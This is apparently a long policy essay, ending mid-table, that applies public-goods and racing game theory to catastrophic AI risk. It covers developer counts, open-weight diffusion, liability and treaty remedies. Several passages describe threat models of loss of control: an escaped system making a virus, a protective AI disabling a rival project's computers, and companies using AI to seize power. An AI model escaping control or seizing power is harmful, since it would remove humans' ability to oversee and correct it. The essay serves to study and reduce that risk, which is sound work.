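Suppose that n developers each build an AI system that could cause a catastrophe nobody can escape. Developer number i has a probability pᵢ of losing control, and the failures are independent, meaning that one developer's failure makes another's neither more nor less likely. The world avoids a catastrophe only if every developer does. Independent probabilities multiply, so the chance S of no catastrophe is

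S = (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ).

When all the risks are small, the product is close to 1 − (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ), because the other terms from multiplying out the brackets, such as p₁ × p₂, are tiny. With three developers at 1 per cent each, the exact answer is 97.03 per cent and the approximation gives 97 per cent. Aggregate effort is then a good description, since removing a given amount of risk helps about equally whichever developer removes it.

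Now suppose two developers each have a 1 per cent risk and the third has a 20 per cent risk. These numbers are invented to show the arithmetic, and nobody knows the real ones.

| Change | Chance of no catastrophe |
|---|---|
| None | 78.4% |
| The two careful developers halve their risks | 79.2% |
| The two careful developers eliminate their risks | 80.0% |
| The careless developer halves its risk | 88.2% |

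Even if the careful developers made their own systems completely safe, the chance of no catastrophe would not rise above 80 per cent. This is close to a weakest-link problem, but reducing the smaller risks still helps. Taking one percentage point off the large risk adds 0.98 points to the chance of no catastrophe, while taking one point off a small risk adds 0.79. The careless developer matters so much mainly because it has far more risk to remove. If its risk were 90 per cent, taking one point off a small risk would add only about 0.1 points, so the careful developers' efforts would make little difference.

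Real failures are probably not independent. Developers read the same papers and train their models in similar ways, so a flaw in a common method could make several of them fail together. In the extreme case, the careless developer fails whenever a careful one does. The chance of no catastrophe is then 80 per cent, and halving the careful developers' risks does not change it, so safety depends entirely on the weakest link.

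Correlation matters more when many developers have similar risks. If five developers each have a 10 per cent risk, the chance of no catastrophe is 59 per cent when their failures are independent and 90 per cent when they all fail together or not at all. In the second case, a sixth developer with the same flaw would add no danger, and a single discovery that fixed the flaw could remove the risk for everyone who used it. One developer's carelessness may also raise the others' risks if they cut testing short to keep up with that developer. Getting the careless developer to slow down would then be worth even more than the table shows.

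### Who rides free and who needs help

The way efforts combine affects how much free-riding to expect and who should get any available money. Cornes and Hartley (2007), in *Weak links, good shots and other public good games*, analyse players who each divide their income between a public good and their own consumption. When the public good depends on the sum of contributions, moving income from one contributor to another leaves the total unchanged, as long as both still contribute afterwards. The recipient contributes more, and the giver contributes less by the same amount. If AI safety worked this way, a grant between two states already paying for it would not increase total effort, at least if effort cost them both the same.

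Under the weakest link, free-riding makes little sense, because a player who does less than the others also lowers the level of the good it receives. But the group may settle on too low a level, as with the builders of the city wall. Each player has a level it would choose if it could count on everyone to match it, and any common level between zero and the lowest of these is an equilibrium, meaning that no player gains by changing its effort alone. In this case, money should go to the player who would otherwise do least.

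Few real cases are that strict. Cornes and Hartley also study "weaker-link" goods, for which low efforts count for much more than high ones but the high ones still count for something. In its simplest form, their rule for combining efforts g₁ to gₙ into a level G is

G = (g₁^ρ + g₂^ρ + … + gₙ^ρ)^(1/ρ).

With ρ = 1 this is the plain sum. As ρ falls towards minus infinity it approaches the smallest effort, and as ρ rises towards infinity it approaches the largest. Weaker-link goods have a negative ρ. With ρ = −1 and the efforts of 8, 5 and 2 from the earlier example, the level of the good is 1.21. Raising the 2 to 3 lifts it to 1.52, but raising the 8 to 9 lifts it only to 1.23. An extra unit of effort from the least careful party therefore raises the level about fifteen times as much here as one from the most careful.

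When ρ is close to zero, the efforts in effect multiply together, as do the developers' chances of avoiding failure. The product formula is therefore a mild kind of weaker link, and it shares the helpful property that a player's effort achieves more when the others do more. While the third developer has a 20 per cent risk, cutting a careful developer's risk by one percentage point raises the chance that every developer avoids failure by 0.79 points. The same cut would raise it by 0.98 points if the third developer were as careful as the rest. This property reduces the temptation to free-ride and can even reverse it.

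Cornes and Hartley prove that, under ordinary assumptions about what players want, a weaker-link game has only one equilibrium. That single outcome can be a bad one, whereas under a strict weakest link a group can end up at almost any level of contribution, good or bad. Suppose each player has an income of 12 and a payoff equal to what it keeps multiplied by the level of the public good. Under a strict weakest link, the players could all contribute 6, which is the best they can do. If the rule is very close to a weakest link but not strictly one, each player contributes about 12/(n + 1) in equilibrium, where n is the number of players. That is 4 each with two players, 3 with three and 1 with eleven.

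When n players contribute equally, an extra unit from one of them raises the good by only about 1/n of a unit, though that player supplies the whole unit. Contributions therefore shrink towards zero as the number of players grows. By this reasoning, a new AI developer could make the others less careful even if it took exactly as much care as they did.

Free-riding is worst under best shot, where only the largest contribution counts. In Cornes and Hartley's example, two players each have an income of 8, and each player's payoff is the income they keep multiplied by the largest contribution. If one contributes 4, that player gets 4 × 4 = 16, while the free-rider gets 8 × 4 = 32. Each would rather be the free-rider, so both may wait for the other to contribute.

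A gift can solve this. If the player who expects to pay gives 4 to the other, the incomes become 4 and 12, and only the richer player still has reason to contribute. That player contributes 6, so the payoffs are 24 for the giver and 36 for the recipient, and both are better off than before. Under best shot, a player can therefore gain by giving money to the party best able to do the job, whereas under weakest link the money should go to the party least able to do it. A government that funds AI safety has to decide whether to help the best laboratory or the worst.

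### What people do in experiments

People free-ride far less than the traditional theory of public goods implies. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) suspected that this was partly because the amount of many goods is not simply the sum of what people contribute. They expected the least free-riding when the amount depends on the smallest contribution (weakest link) and the most when it depends on the largest (best shot). They tested subjects under both of these rules and under the simple sum. The subjects' behaviour strongly confirmed the predictions when they moved one after another, but they made only partial progress towards what theory recommends when they had to submit sealed bids at the same time. Developers who can check each other's precautions may therefore do better than developers who have to guess.

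Larger groups found weakest-link games harder. In *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (1990), van Huyck, Battalio and Beil had groups of 14 to 16 students choose an effort from 1 to 7 without talking to each other. After each round the students learned only the lowest effort in the group. According to Crawford's *An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results* (1991), each student received 60 cents, plus 20 cents for each unit of the group's lowest effort, minus 10 cents for each unit of their own. Each student therefore earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7, and 70 cents if everyone chose 1. A student who chose 7 when somebody else chose 1 earned 10 cents.

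| Version of the game | Group | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Effort costs 10 cents a unit | 14 to 16 | 72% at the lowest effort within ten rounds |
| Effort is free | 14 to 16 | 96% at the highest effort by the fifth round |
| Effort costs 10 cents again | 14 to 16 | 84% at the lowest effort within five rounds |
| Effort costs 10 cents, same partner throughout | Pairs | 90% at the highest effort within seven rounds |
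| Effort costs 10 cents, new partner each round | Pairs | No clear trend |

The students in the large groups weren't confused, since they chose well when effort was free. Crawford attributes their failure to uncertainty about what the others would do. Suppose a student in a group of 15 thinks each of the other 14 has a 95 per cent chance of choosing 7 and will otherwise choose 1. The chance that all 14 choose 7 is only about 49 per cent. Choosing 7 is then worth about 69 cents on average, slightly less than the 70 cents the student is certain to get by choosing 1. With a single partner who is equally reliable, choosing 7 is worth $1.24. So a large group can fail even when each member thinks each of the others is very likely to choose 7.

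Di Girolamo (2015) found a similar effect in groups closer in size to the number of leading AI developers. In a ten-round version of the game, groups of three coordinated better than groups of six.

Developers have some advantages over these students. They can talk, make agreements and let inspectors in, and they face the same few rivals for years, much as the fixed pairs did. But carelessness saved a student only a few cents, while a developer that skips precautions may win the market, and its government may hope to gain much more than that.

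### How many developers count

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many tests of a model's abilities into a single score. Its May 2026 data include these models, each the highest-scoring one listed for its developer.

| Developer | Country | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | United States | GPT-5.5 Pro | 159.4 |
| Google DeepMind | United States | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 156.6 |
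| Anthropic | United States | Claude Opus 4.7 | 156.2 |
| Meta | United States | Muse Spark | 155.1 |
| Moonshot | China | Kimi K2.6 | 151.6 |
| Alibaba | China | Qwen 3.6 Max (Preview) | 150.2 |
| Z.ai | China | GLM-5.1 | 149.9 |

In May, four American companies scored within about four points of each other, and three Chinese companies were a little further back. The scores are so rough that even the ranges Epoch AI gives for GPT-5.5 Pro and Kimi K2.6 overlap, and the order has probably changed since OpenAI and Anthropic released stronger models. Still, the group of companies developing the most capable systems is closer in size to Di Girolamo's groups than to the ones that failed so badly in 1990. If only these companies could cause a catastrophe, an agreement between them would be difficult but not absurd.

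The number grows quickly once a capable model has open weights. Weights are the values, set during training, that determine how a model behaves. If the developer publishes them, anyone with enough hardware can run the model, change it or remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot take it back. Kimi K2.6 is one such model. Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson found in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* (May 2026) that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index, since January. This was up slightly from Epoch AI's earlier estimate of three months and 7 points.

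The lag is longer by some measures. In Epoch AI's test of whether models can follow the assembly of IKEA furniture, open-weight models were about seven months behind. The forum post *How far behind are open models?* compares public tests with private ones, which are harder for developers to prepare for, and concludes that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. But even a lag of eight months would give governments little time to prepare before anyone could download a model with a dangerous capability.

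To use invented numbers again, if five companies each have a 1 per cent risk of causing a catastrophe, there is a 95 per cent chance that none occurs. With a thousand independent users of an open model, each with a 0.1 per cent risk, that chance falls to 37 per cent. The danger comes from the number of users rather than from any especially careless one, so persuading one of them to take more care achieves almost nothing. This calculation probably overstates the danger, because people running the same weights are likely to see the same failures. By the time an open model has that many users, the leading companies will also have newer models to defend against it.

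The need for computing power could limit the number of dangerous users, because training a leading model takes a great many chips and running one at scale takes quite a lot. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that capital spending by hyperscalers, the few companies that operate the largest data centres, has quadrupled since GPT-4's release in 2023, and that demand for AI output seems to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply it. Very few newcomers could match that spending, though it isn't a direct measure of the hyperscalers' share of the world's chips.

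Developers with less computing power have stayed close to the leaders. Epoch AI's rough estimates imply that OpenAI used about eleven times as much computing power to train GPT-5 as Moonshot used for Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model released less than six months later. Kimi K2.5 scores 148.2, compared with 150.0 for GPT-5. Restricting chips may therefore do more to limit how many copies of a dangerous system people can run than to limit who can build one.

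### Making up for a careless developer

One excellent developer might protect everyone by finding a better way to align AI. Discovery is a best-shot good, but protection depends on which developers use the method. Suppose a new method cuts any developer's risk to a tenth. If only the two careful developers adopt it, the chance of no catastrophe rises from 78.4 to 79.8 per cent. If only the careless developer adopts it, the chance rises to 96.0 per cent. If all three do, it rises to 97.8 per cent. Almost all of the benefit therefore depends on the careless developer, which seems the least likely to adopt the method.

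*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives several reasons why useful precautions may not spread. Well-meaning companies face pressure from shareholders to cut corners, and countries may sign an agreement but secretly keep developing AI through classified programmes or private firms. Legal duties can also disappear. A 2023 American executive order required companies building powerful models to share safety details with the government, but that oversight ended after the administration changed.

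The drawbacks of using a safety method may matter more than the difficulty of finding it. In the 1990 experiment, almost everybody chose the highest effort when it was free, and most chose the lowest when effort cost 10 cents a unit. Even a careless developer would want a method that also made AI more useful, so it would need no treaty, but a method that made a model noticeably slower or weaker would need inspection and penalties.

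A protective AI, built to stop runaway systems or block the damage they do, would not need the careless developer's cooperation. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) considers whether defensive technology could limit the harm from a loss of control. Such technology would have to work in every relevant domain, including against every weapon of mass destruction, and some future technologies may be much easier to use as weapons than to defend against. So even if one country could supply the best defence in each domain, overall protection would still depend on the weakest of those defences. For example, perfect defences against hacking would do little against an escaped system that can make a new biological virus.

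Having the better AI doesn't always help the defender. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) gives the example of a very capable protein-prediction model, which may not easily find cures for toxic agents developed with a weaker one. If model performance in a field approaches a ceiling, the leader also loses most of its advantage, and the outcome then depends on whether attack or defence is easier. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it.

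Software looks more promising, but its users still have to install the patches, and an attacker needs only one flaw that somebody has overlooked. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) contrasts Chrome, which gets frequent updates, with critical infrastructure, where operators often can't install patches in time. Some of these systems must run without interruption, some depend on old software, and some use software whose maker has gone out of business.

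Open-weight models trail the leading ones by perhaps four to eight months, so a leading developer that builds a defence against systems like its own has about that long to get it into use before anyone can download a comparable system. That may be enough time to protect a web browser, but it is unlikely to be enough for a power plant that can't be shut down for repairs.

A protective AI could work without anyone else adopting it only if it stopped the careless project itself, for instance by disabling its computers. It would need a long lead over every other system, and no developer had one in Epoch AI's data from May. Its owners would also have to be sure they could control it, and a government whose project they disabled would probably see that as an attack. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* mentions surveillance as a milder way to prevent harm once many people have advanced AI, but also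 raises the question of how to stop AI companies from using AI to seize power.

### Whose effort counts and who can escape

Whether safety is a weakest-link or a best-shot good depends on how developers' efforts combine to produce it, which has no bearing on whether anyone can be excluded from it. A summary of a primer on collective action and AI in the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* treats these as separate influences on how hard cooperation is, listing both the nature of the good and the degree to which the outcome depends on one actor or several.

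A proposal in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) shows how one project could produce both public and excludable goods. Governments and companies would pool researchers, computing power and access to models in an international project on AI safety. The project would publish its safety findings for everyone, but it could license commercially valuable inventions to member states at a low price to encourage countries to join. The same people would produce both in the same way, but outsiders would get only the safety findings.

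Even if one careless developer can undo everyone else's work, it doesn't follow that every state would suffer. A group of companies that share a private network is only as secure as its least secure member, but a break-in there needn't hurt anyone outside the group. Harm can also be inescapable without its prevention depending on the least careful actor. Nobody could escape the impact of a large enough asteroid, but a single country could prevent it.

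In the product formula, a failure anywhere harms everyone. Suppose instead that the three developers are in three different states, and that one of the two careful states builds a shield that stops half of all failures abroad from reaching it. That state's chance of avoiding catastrophe rises from 78.4 to 88.7 per cent, slightly more than the 88.2 per cent it would have reached by persuading the careless developer to halve its risk. The other two states stay at 78.4 per cent, whereas persuasion would have raised all three to 88.2. A state that looks only to its own safety will still build the shield unless persuasion is cheaper.

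## Whether a harm shared by all restrains any racing state

A state without such a shield would suffer as much as anyone else if its own AI project went wrong. This might make it cautious, much as the prospect of retaliation makes nuclear powers reluctant to strike first. Economists and philosophers have tested the idea with mathematical models. In some models, states hold back if the shared harm is large enough, but in one the size of the harm makes no difference.

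### Enmity between racing teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random skill level between 0 and µ and chooses a level of precautions s between 0 (none) and 1 (complete). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its skill minus s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

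Each team gets 0 from a disaster, no matter who caused it, and 1 from its own success. It gets 1 − e from a rival's success, where e measures the *enmity* between the teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who succeeds, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how skilled anyone is, including itself. A team that cuts its precautions by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. But it already had a 1-in-n chance of winning, and in that case it has only made its own AI more dangerous, at an expected cost of ε/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, which happens at

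s = µ/(en).

If µ is larger than en, they take complete precautions. Teams are therefore less careful when they dislike each other more and when there are more of them. With µ = 1, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill | 0% | 50% | 60% | 80% |
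| Only their own skill | 56% | 67% | 72% | 83% |
| Everybody's skill | 42% | 67% | 67% | 83% |

In every column, the race is safest when teams don't know where they stand. A team that knows its closest rival is just behind has a strong reason to cut corners, while a team that knows nothing can only guess whether cutting corners would help.

The model always values a disaster at 0, but it accounts for the disaster's size through the enmity, e. Suppose a team values its own success at 100, a rival's success at 0 and a disaster at −1,000. Compared with its own success, a rival's success is 100 worse and a disaster is 1,100 worse, so e is 100/1,100, or about 0.09. A worse disaster makes e smaller, and lower enmity always reduces the risk in this model. A shared harm therefore makes the teams more careful here, provided they consider it much worse than losing.

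A shared harm may not restrain governments. Rendall and colleagues think officials could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) defines a state's security as its own AI capability minus ψ times its rival's, where ψ is a "rivalry coefficient". Under this definition, any state that pauses alone becomes less secure, so no state pauses. But the formula leaves out catastrophe from misalignment, because the paper treats domination by a rival as an immediate danger and misalignment as a later one. We therefore can't use it to determine whether the prospect of catastrophe would deter a state that took it seriously.

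### Restraint that neither side wants to break

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), researchers at the American policy research organisation RAND, explicitly model the harm. Two countries each choose between developing AGI at a normal pace and accelerating. The country that reaches AGI first receives A and the other receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both suffer a harm c, which covers misuse and war between great powers as well as loss of control.

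Suppose the rival is developing at the normal pace. By accelerating, a country raises its chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − x, which is worth (0.5 − x)(A − B), but it also suffers the shared harm c. If the gain is larger than c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma and both accelerate. If c is larger, neither gains by breaking mutual restraint, so restraint can last. For example, with A = 100, B = 0 and x = 0.2, the gain is 30, so restraint can last if the shared harm is above 30.

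Mutual acceleration can also last, however large the shared harm c is. Once its rival accelerates, a country suffers c whatever it does, so holding back does not reduce that harm and only lowers the country's chance of being first. Economists call this a coordination game, and it is the trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman described.

A post on the forum LessWrong, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, works out how likely the catastrophe has to be. It assumes that a mutual pause is worth 0 and that a state which builds superintelligence alone is certain to be first. If W is the value of winning and D the loss in a catastrophe, breaking the pause is a bad bet once the chance of catastrophe exceeds

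W/(W + D).

If a catastrophe is 9 times as bad as winning is good, a 10 per cent chance of it is enough to deter a state from racing, and if it is 99 times as bad, 1 per cent is enough. How bad it would be to lose the race doesn't matter, because a state considering breaking a pause is comparing winning with not racing at all. One commenter objects that the people who decide may value winning more than this suggests, since superintelligence might let them live far longer.

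### A harm that cancels out

David Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, which first appeared in December 2025 and which he revised in May 2026, comes to the opposite conclusion. In his model two states are close to deploying AGI worth V. The AGI is aligned with probability π, which rises with the time spent on safety research. Deploying it costs I. If the AGI is aligned, the state that deployed first (the leader) gets a share 1 − S of the value and the follower gets S, which he expects to be close to zero. If it is misaligned, each state loses D. The expected payoffs are

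Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected catastrophe, (1 − π)D, is the same in both. A state that is deciding whether to go first or second looks at the difference between the two payoffs, and there the catastrophe cancels out:

Leader − Follower = (1 − 2S)πV − I.

Each state therefore wants to go first as soon as V exceeds I/((1 − 2S)π), and D has no influence on this.

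Unlike a racing state, a state without a rival would deploy only if it expected to gain by doing so, and a larger D would make it wait for a larger V. With π = 0.8, S = 0, I = 8 and D = 1,000, it would wait until V reached 260, whereas two racing states would deploy at 10. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region", because racing states deploy there even though they expect to lose by it. If D doubles, the top of the region rises to 510 but the bottom stays at 10, so a worse catastrophe increases the expected loss from deploying without making racing states less likely to deploy.

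He contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, where a state can avoid retaliation by not striking first. Retaliation therefore threatens only the attacker, and the more destructive it is, the more it deters. Holding back doesn't protect a state from a rival's runaway AGI, so on his account the harm deters no one because it is non-excludable.

Tan attributes his disagreement with RAND to the two models describing different stages of a race. Abraham and colleagues ask whether states would start one, while he asks what states do once a race is under way and each assumes the other will accelerate. His explanation is mostly right, and it makes the disagreement smaller than it looks. In RAND's model, the shared harm also cancels out whenever the rival accelerates, and Tan's payoffs don't include an outcome in which both states hold back.

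### Both results in one game

An example with invented numbers produces both results. Two states can each race to deploy AGI or hold back. The prize for going first is 100, the chance of catastrophe is 0.2, and a catastrophe means a loss of 1,000 for each state. Mutual restraint is worth 50 to each. Going first yields 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 1,000 = −120, and going second yields −200. If both race, each has an even chance of going first, so each expects −160.

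| One state's payoff | Its rival holds back | Its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| It holds back | 50 | −200 |
| It races | −120 | −160 |

A state that expects its rival to race will race too, because −160 is better than −200. But if both states are holding back, neither gains by racing, because its payoff would fall from 50 to −120. If a catastrophe cost only 100, a state would get 60 from racing alone, −20 from holding back while its rival raced, and 20 if both raced. Racing would then be better whatever the rival did, and the states would be in a prisoner's dilemma. They are in this dilemma whenever a catastrophe would cost less than 150.

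Real governments are rarely certain what a rival will do. In the table, racing leaves a state 170 worse off if its rival holds back and 40 better off if its rival races. Holding back therefore has the higher expected payoff if the chance that the rival holds back is above 40/(40 + 170), or 19 per cent. If the harm from the catastrophe is raised to 10,000, the 170 becomes 1,970, so a 2 per cent chance is enough. The 40 stays the same because, when the rival races, the harm is the same whatever the state does and so cancels. A worse catastrophe therefore restrains a state unless the state is practically certain that its rival will race. The cancellation result applies when the state is certain of this.

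Fear of being dominated, by contrast, pushes states to race. Suppose a state would lose 1,000 from a rival's safe victory, the same as from a catastrophe (an enmity of 1). Going second then yields −1,000 and a mutual race −560, so the state needs a 72 per cent chance that its rival will hold back before it will hold back too. Governments that see AI as a struggle for survival between countries may therefore race even if they take the danger seriously.

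### When one state suffers less

The argument so far has assumed that both states suffer equally. Tan makes the same assumption and leaves unequal harm to later research. Abraham and colleagues mention as a limitation that one country may be better than another at shifting the risks onto others.

Suppose the state that deploys AGI still loses 1,000 in a catastrophe, but the bystander loses only a share s of that. Going second now yields −200s, while going first still yields −120, so going first is better only if s is above 0.6.

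| Bystander's share of the loss | Going first | Going second | If the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −120 | −200 | Race too |
| 0.6 | −120 | −120 | Makes no difference |
| 0.3 | −120 | −60 | Hold back |

If s is 0.3, a state does better by holding back no matter what its rival does, so neither needs to trust the other. Harm concentrated on the developer can thus restrain it more than harm shared by all, even though the total harm is smaller. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that countries have no need to race if AI accidents are mostly local.

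Self-protection can have the opposite effect, because a good shield may also protect a state from its own accidents. If one state can avoid 90 per cent of the loss, no matter who causes the catastrophe, it loses only 100. Racing alone then yields 60, which is more than the 50 from mutual restraint. In this example, a state will break the agreement if its shield stops more than 85 per cent of the loss. A rival without a shield would expect this and race as well. Self-protection therefore makes it safer to hold back when it works only against other states' accidents, but it makes recklessness safer when it also works against the state's own.

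### Making the developer pay

A government can also concentrate the harm on the developer by making it pay. If the leader owes an extra sum after a failure and the follower doesn't, the harm no longer cancels out. Tan calculates that the developer should owe 2D, because the two states together lose twice what either loses alone. It would then deploy only if the two states together could expect to gain.

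In the worked game, 2D is 2,000, but any liability above 400 would stop this particular race. Going first is worth 80 more than going second, and the developer would pay only in the one case in five that ends in catastrophe. A liability of 2,000 would hold states back until the prize was worth 500. However, the factor of 2 counts only the two racing states. If each bystander state would suffer just as much, the same reasoning with N states gives a liability of N × D.

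Tan acknowledges that nobody can pay twice the cost of global ruin, so he thinks liability works best for disasters that people survive. He also wants developers to deposit money, in an escrow account or through a catastrophe bond, before they deploy anything. They would lose it if they deployed without an independent safety certificate, even if nothing went wrong. This helps more than his formula suggests, because a developer that is sure to lose 400 by skipping the certificate has as much reason to wait as one that faces a 20 per cent chance of owing 2,000.

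A government could impose such a rule on companies. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) makes the related proposal that frontier AI companies be required to insure against catastrophic risks, and predicts that insurers would insist on minimum precautions. But no authority could make the United States or China pay a deposit, so states would have to agree to it among themselves. A state that expected AGI to give it dominance over its rivals might also consider the deposit a small price.

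### Sharing the prize

The other remedy is to make winning less valuable. If the follower's share S rises to one half, neither state gains by going first, and each can wait until deployment is worthwhile in itself. The share that delays deployment for as long as the two states together would want is

S* = (1 − π)D/(I + 2(1 − π)D).

With π = 0.8, D = 1,000 and I = 8, the leader would have to give up 49 per cent. Tan suggests a treaty with a "windfall clause", which would redistribute the profits from AGI, and recommends combining it with liability. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) divides the incentive to race into impatience, the danger that a racer creates for others, and the contest for the prize. Liability addresses the danger to others, while sharing the profits addresses the contest.

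A treaty to share the prize of AGI would be hard to enforce, because nobody could force a state to share if AGI really made it dominant. If AGI didn't make one state dominant, the prize would be smaller, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect, and there would be less need for a treaty.

A smaller prize weakens the incentive to race but may not remove it. With V = 100 and I = 8, a leader who keeps 60 per cent still comes out 8 ahead of the follower, so the cancellation result doesn't depend on the winner taking everything. A smaller advantage helps more when two states are still considering restraint. Roussel and colleagues find that it lowers the level of catastrophic harm at which a mutual pause becomes stable, and in RAND's model halving A − B halves the shared harm needed.

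### Whether joining the race adds to the danger

The weakest assumption in Tan's model is that the risk is the same whether or not a state joins the race. The harm cancels out of the state's decision only if this is true, and there are good reasons to doubt it.

If both states deploy AGI and each project has an independent 20 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the combined chance is 36 per cent. In the worked game, a mutual race then yields −328 for each state, so a state would rather hold back and take −200. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* likewise says, in a reply to a comment, that a mutual pause would be the only equilibrium if the loser's misaligned AI could also cause a catastrophe and the risk was high enough.

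Even a small increase in risk can be enough to deter a state from racing. In the game, a state gains from joining the race only if this raises the chance of catastrophe from 20 per cent to less than about 24 per cent. If the harm from a catastrophe is set at 10,000, the limit is about 20.4 per cent. The size of the harm matters a great deal again, because only the part of the risk that a state can't influence cancels out.

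Racing may also make each project more dangerous by leaving less time for safety research, and Rendall and colleagues add that it would make it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on that research. In Tan's model, too, the chance of alignment, π, rises with time. But when he compares going first with going second, he assumes the same chance of alignment in both cases, as if the rival would deploy just as early. If a state's holding back gave its rival the confidence to wait, and the risk fell from 20 per cent to below 12 per cent in the meantime, going second would be better.

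In models where a developer's own choices affect the risk, fear does restrain the developer. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a state that races accepts a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, while a state that pauses to work on safety accepts none but might still win. If the catastrophe is bad enough, a state pauses even while its rival races.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) is harder to reconcile with the cancellation result because it also studies a race under way. Two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop AI, while safety improves at a fixed, slower speed. Once the more capable firm gets ahead of safety, both firms face the risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If the risk is low, the only equilibrium is for both to race. At intermediate levels they may race or slow down together, and at high levels racing is no longer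 an equilibrium.

Their formulas show roughly what "high" means. Suppose that racing together would raise both firms' profits by 10 per cent a year, and that safety improves at half the speed of a race. If racing brings a risk of disaster above 5 per cent a year, the firms do better by advancing only as fast as safety improves. The crucial difference from Tan's model is that a firm can slow down and speed up again. A leader that slows down reduces the danger to itself and can still respond if its rival catches up. In Tan's model, deploying AGI is a single act that nobody can undo, so his result fits the last days of a race better than the years before them.

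A state that believes its own AGI would be safer than its rival's has an extra reason to go first. Tan calls this the "saviour premium", and it equals the loss from a catastrophe, D, times the difference in the chance of alignment. If the risk is 20 per cent for the state and 30 per cent for its rival, and D is 1,000, the premium is 100, more than the 80 the state expects to gain from the prize. The premium grows with D, so the state that most fears a catastrophe may be the keenest to race, and a limited disaster that alarmed everyone could speed up the race. By the same formula, a state that thought its rival more careful would have a reason to let it win, but few governments seem likely to think that.

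### Trust and inspection

A state that can't check on a rival has to guess whether that rival is racing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that countries may find safety measures harder to justify when others don't seem to be adopting comparable ones. Abraham and colleagues conclude that shared incentives will lead to cooperation only if the United States and China can verify each other's commitments.

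Verification is especially valuable if the race lasts for years. Abraham and colleagues extend their model to many rounds, with a probability p that AGI doesn't arrive in any given round. Suppose both countries hold back until one accelerates, after which both accelerate for good. Leaving aside any profits made before AGI arrives, neither country gains by accelerating first if

c > (1 − p)(0.5 − x)(A − B).

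In the earlier example, the right-hand side was 30 without the factor 1 − p. If AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each round, the right-hand side falls to 3, because the country that cheats keeps its head start for only one round. A shared harm of 20 would therefore be enough to deter racing over repeated rounds, although it would not deter it in a single decision.

This works only if the other country notices the cheating quickly. Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to maintain when firms can hide their newest systems for a while, since a firm can then build a bigger lead before its rival responds. *The Tragedy of Productivity* casts doubt on whether repetition will help with AI at all, because it helps only when players are patient, the game has no known end and everyone can observe the players' actions. In the models in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial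 General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), repetition makes competition between the United States and China worse, though adding risks that build up over time could create the conditions for cooperation.

Inspection can also backfire near the end of a race. Tan expects it to calm the early stages, because a leading state that knows its rival is years behind can take its time. But a state that learns its rival is about to deploy AGI may rush out an unsafe system. Armstrong and colleagues similarly found that teams take more risks when they know how skilled their rivals are.

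These results are compatible with the case for verification, because they concern a different kind of information. A state has reason to hold back if it knows a rival is keeping an agreement, but reason to hurry if it knows the rival is close behind. Unfortunately, an inspector who examines the rival's data centres and newest models is likely to learn both.

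## Whether one large state gains enough to pay for prevention alone

A state that can't trust or inspect its rivals could still pay for prevention by itself if its own gain exceeded the whole cost. Olson calls a group with such a member "privileged." The United States is the obvious candidate, since it is rich and home to most of the leading developers, and China is the other.

### What a small cut in risk is worth to Americans

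Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, argue that the American government should spend far more on prevention even if it gives no weight to future generations. They consider nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters together, and define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. The philosopher Toby Ord estimates the risks over a century at 5 per cent for full-scale nuclear war, 3 per cent for engineered pandemics and 10 per cent for AI. From these figures, Shulman and Thornley calculate that the average American has about a 1 per cent chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

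They then ask whether the United States should buy a package of countermeasures for at most $400 billion over a decade. The package includes prototype vaccines, monitoring waste water for new diseases, taking nuclear missiles off high alert, and research on AI safety. They assume it would cut the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points.

To put a price on that, they use the method American agencies apply to road safety, which estimates what people will pay for a small reduction in their own risk of death. If 10,000 people would each pay $700 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, they would together pay $7 million to save one life on average. That sum is called the value of a statistical life, and $7 million is the low end of the US Department of Transportation's range.

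| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
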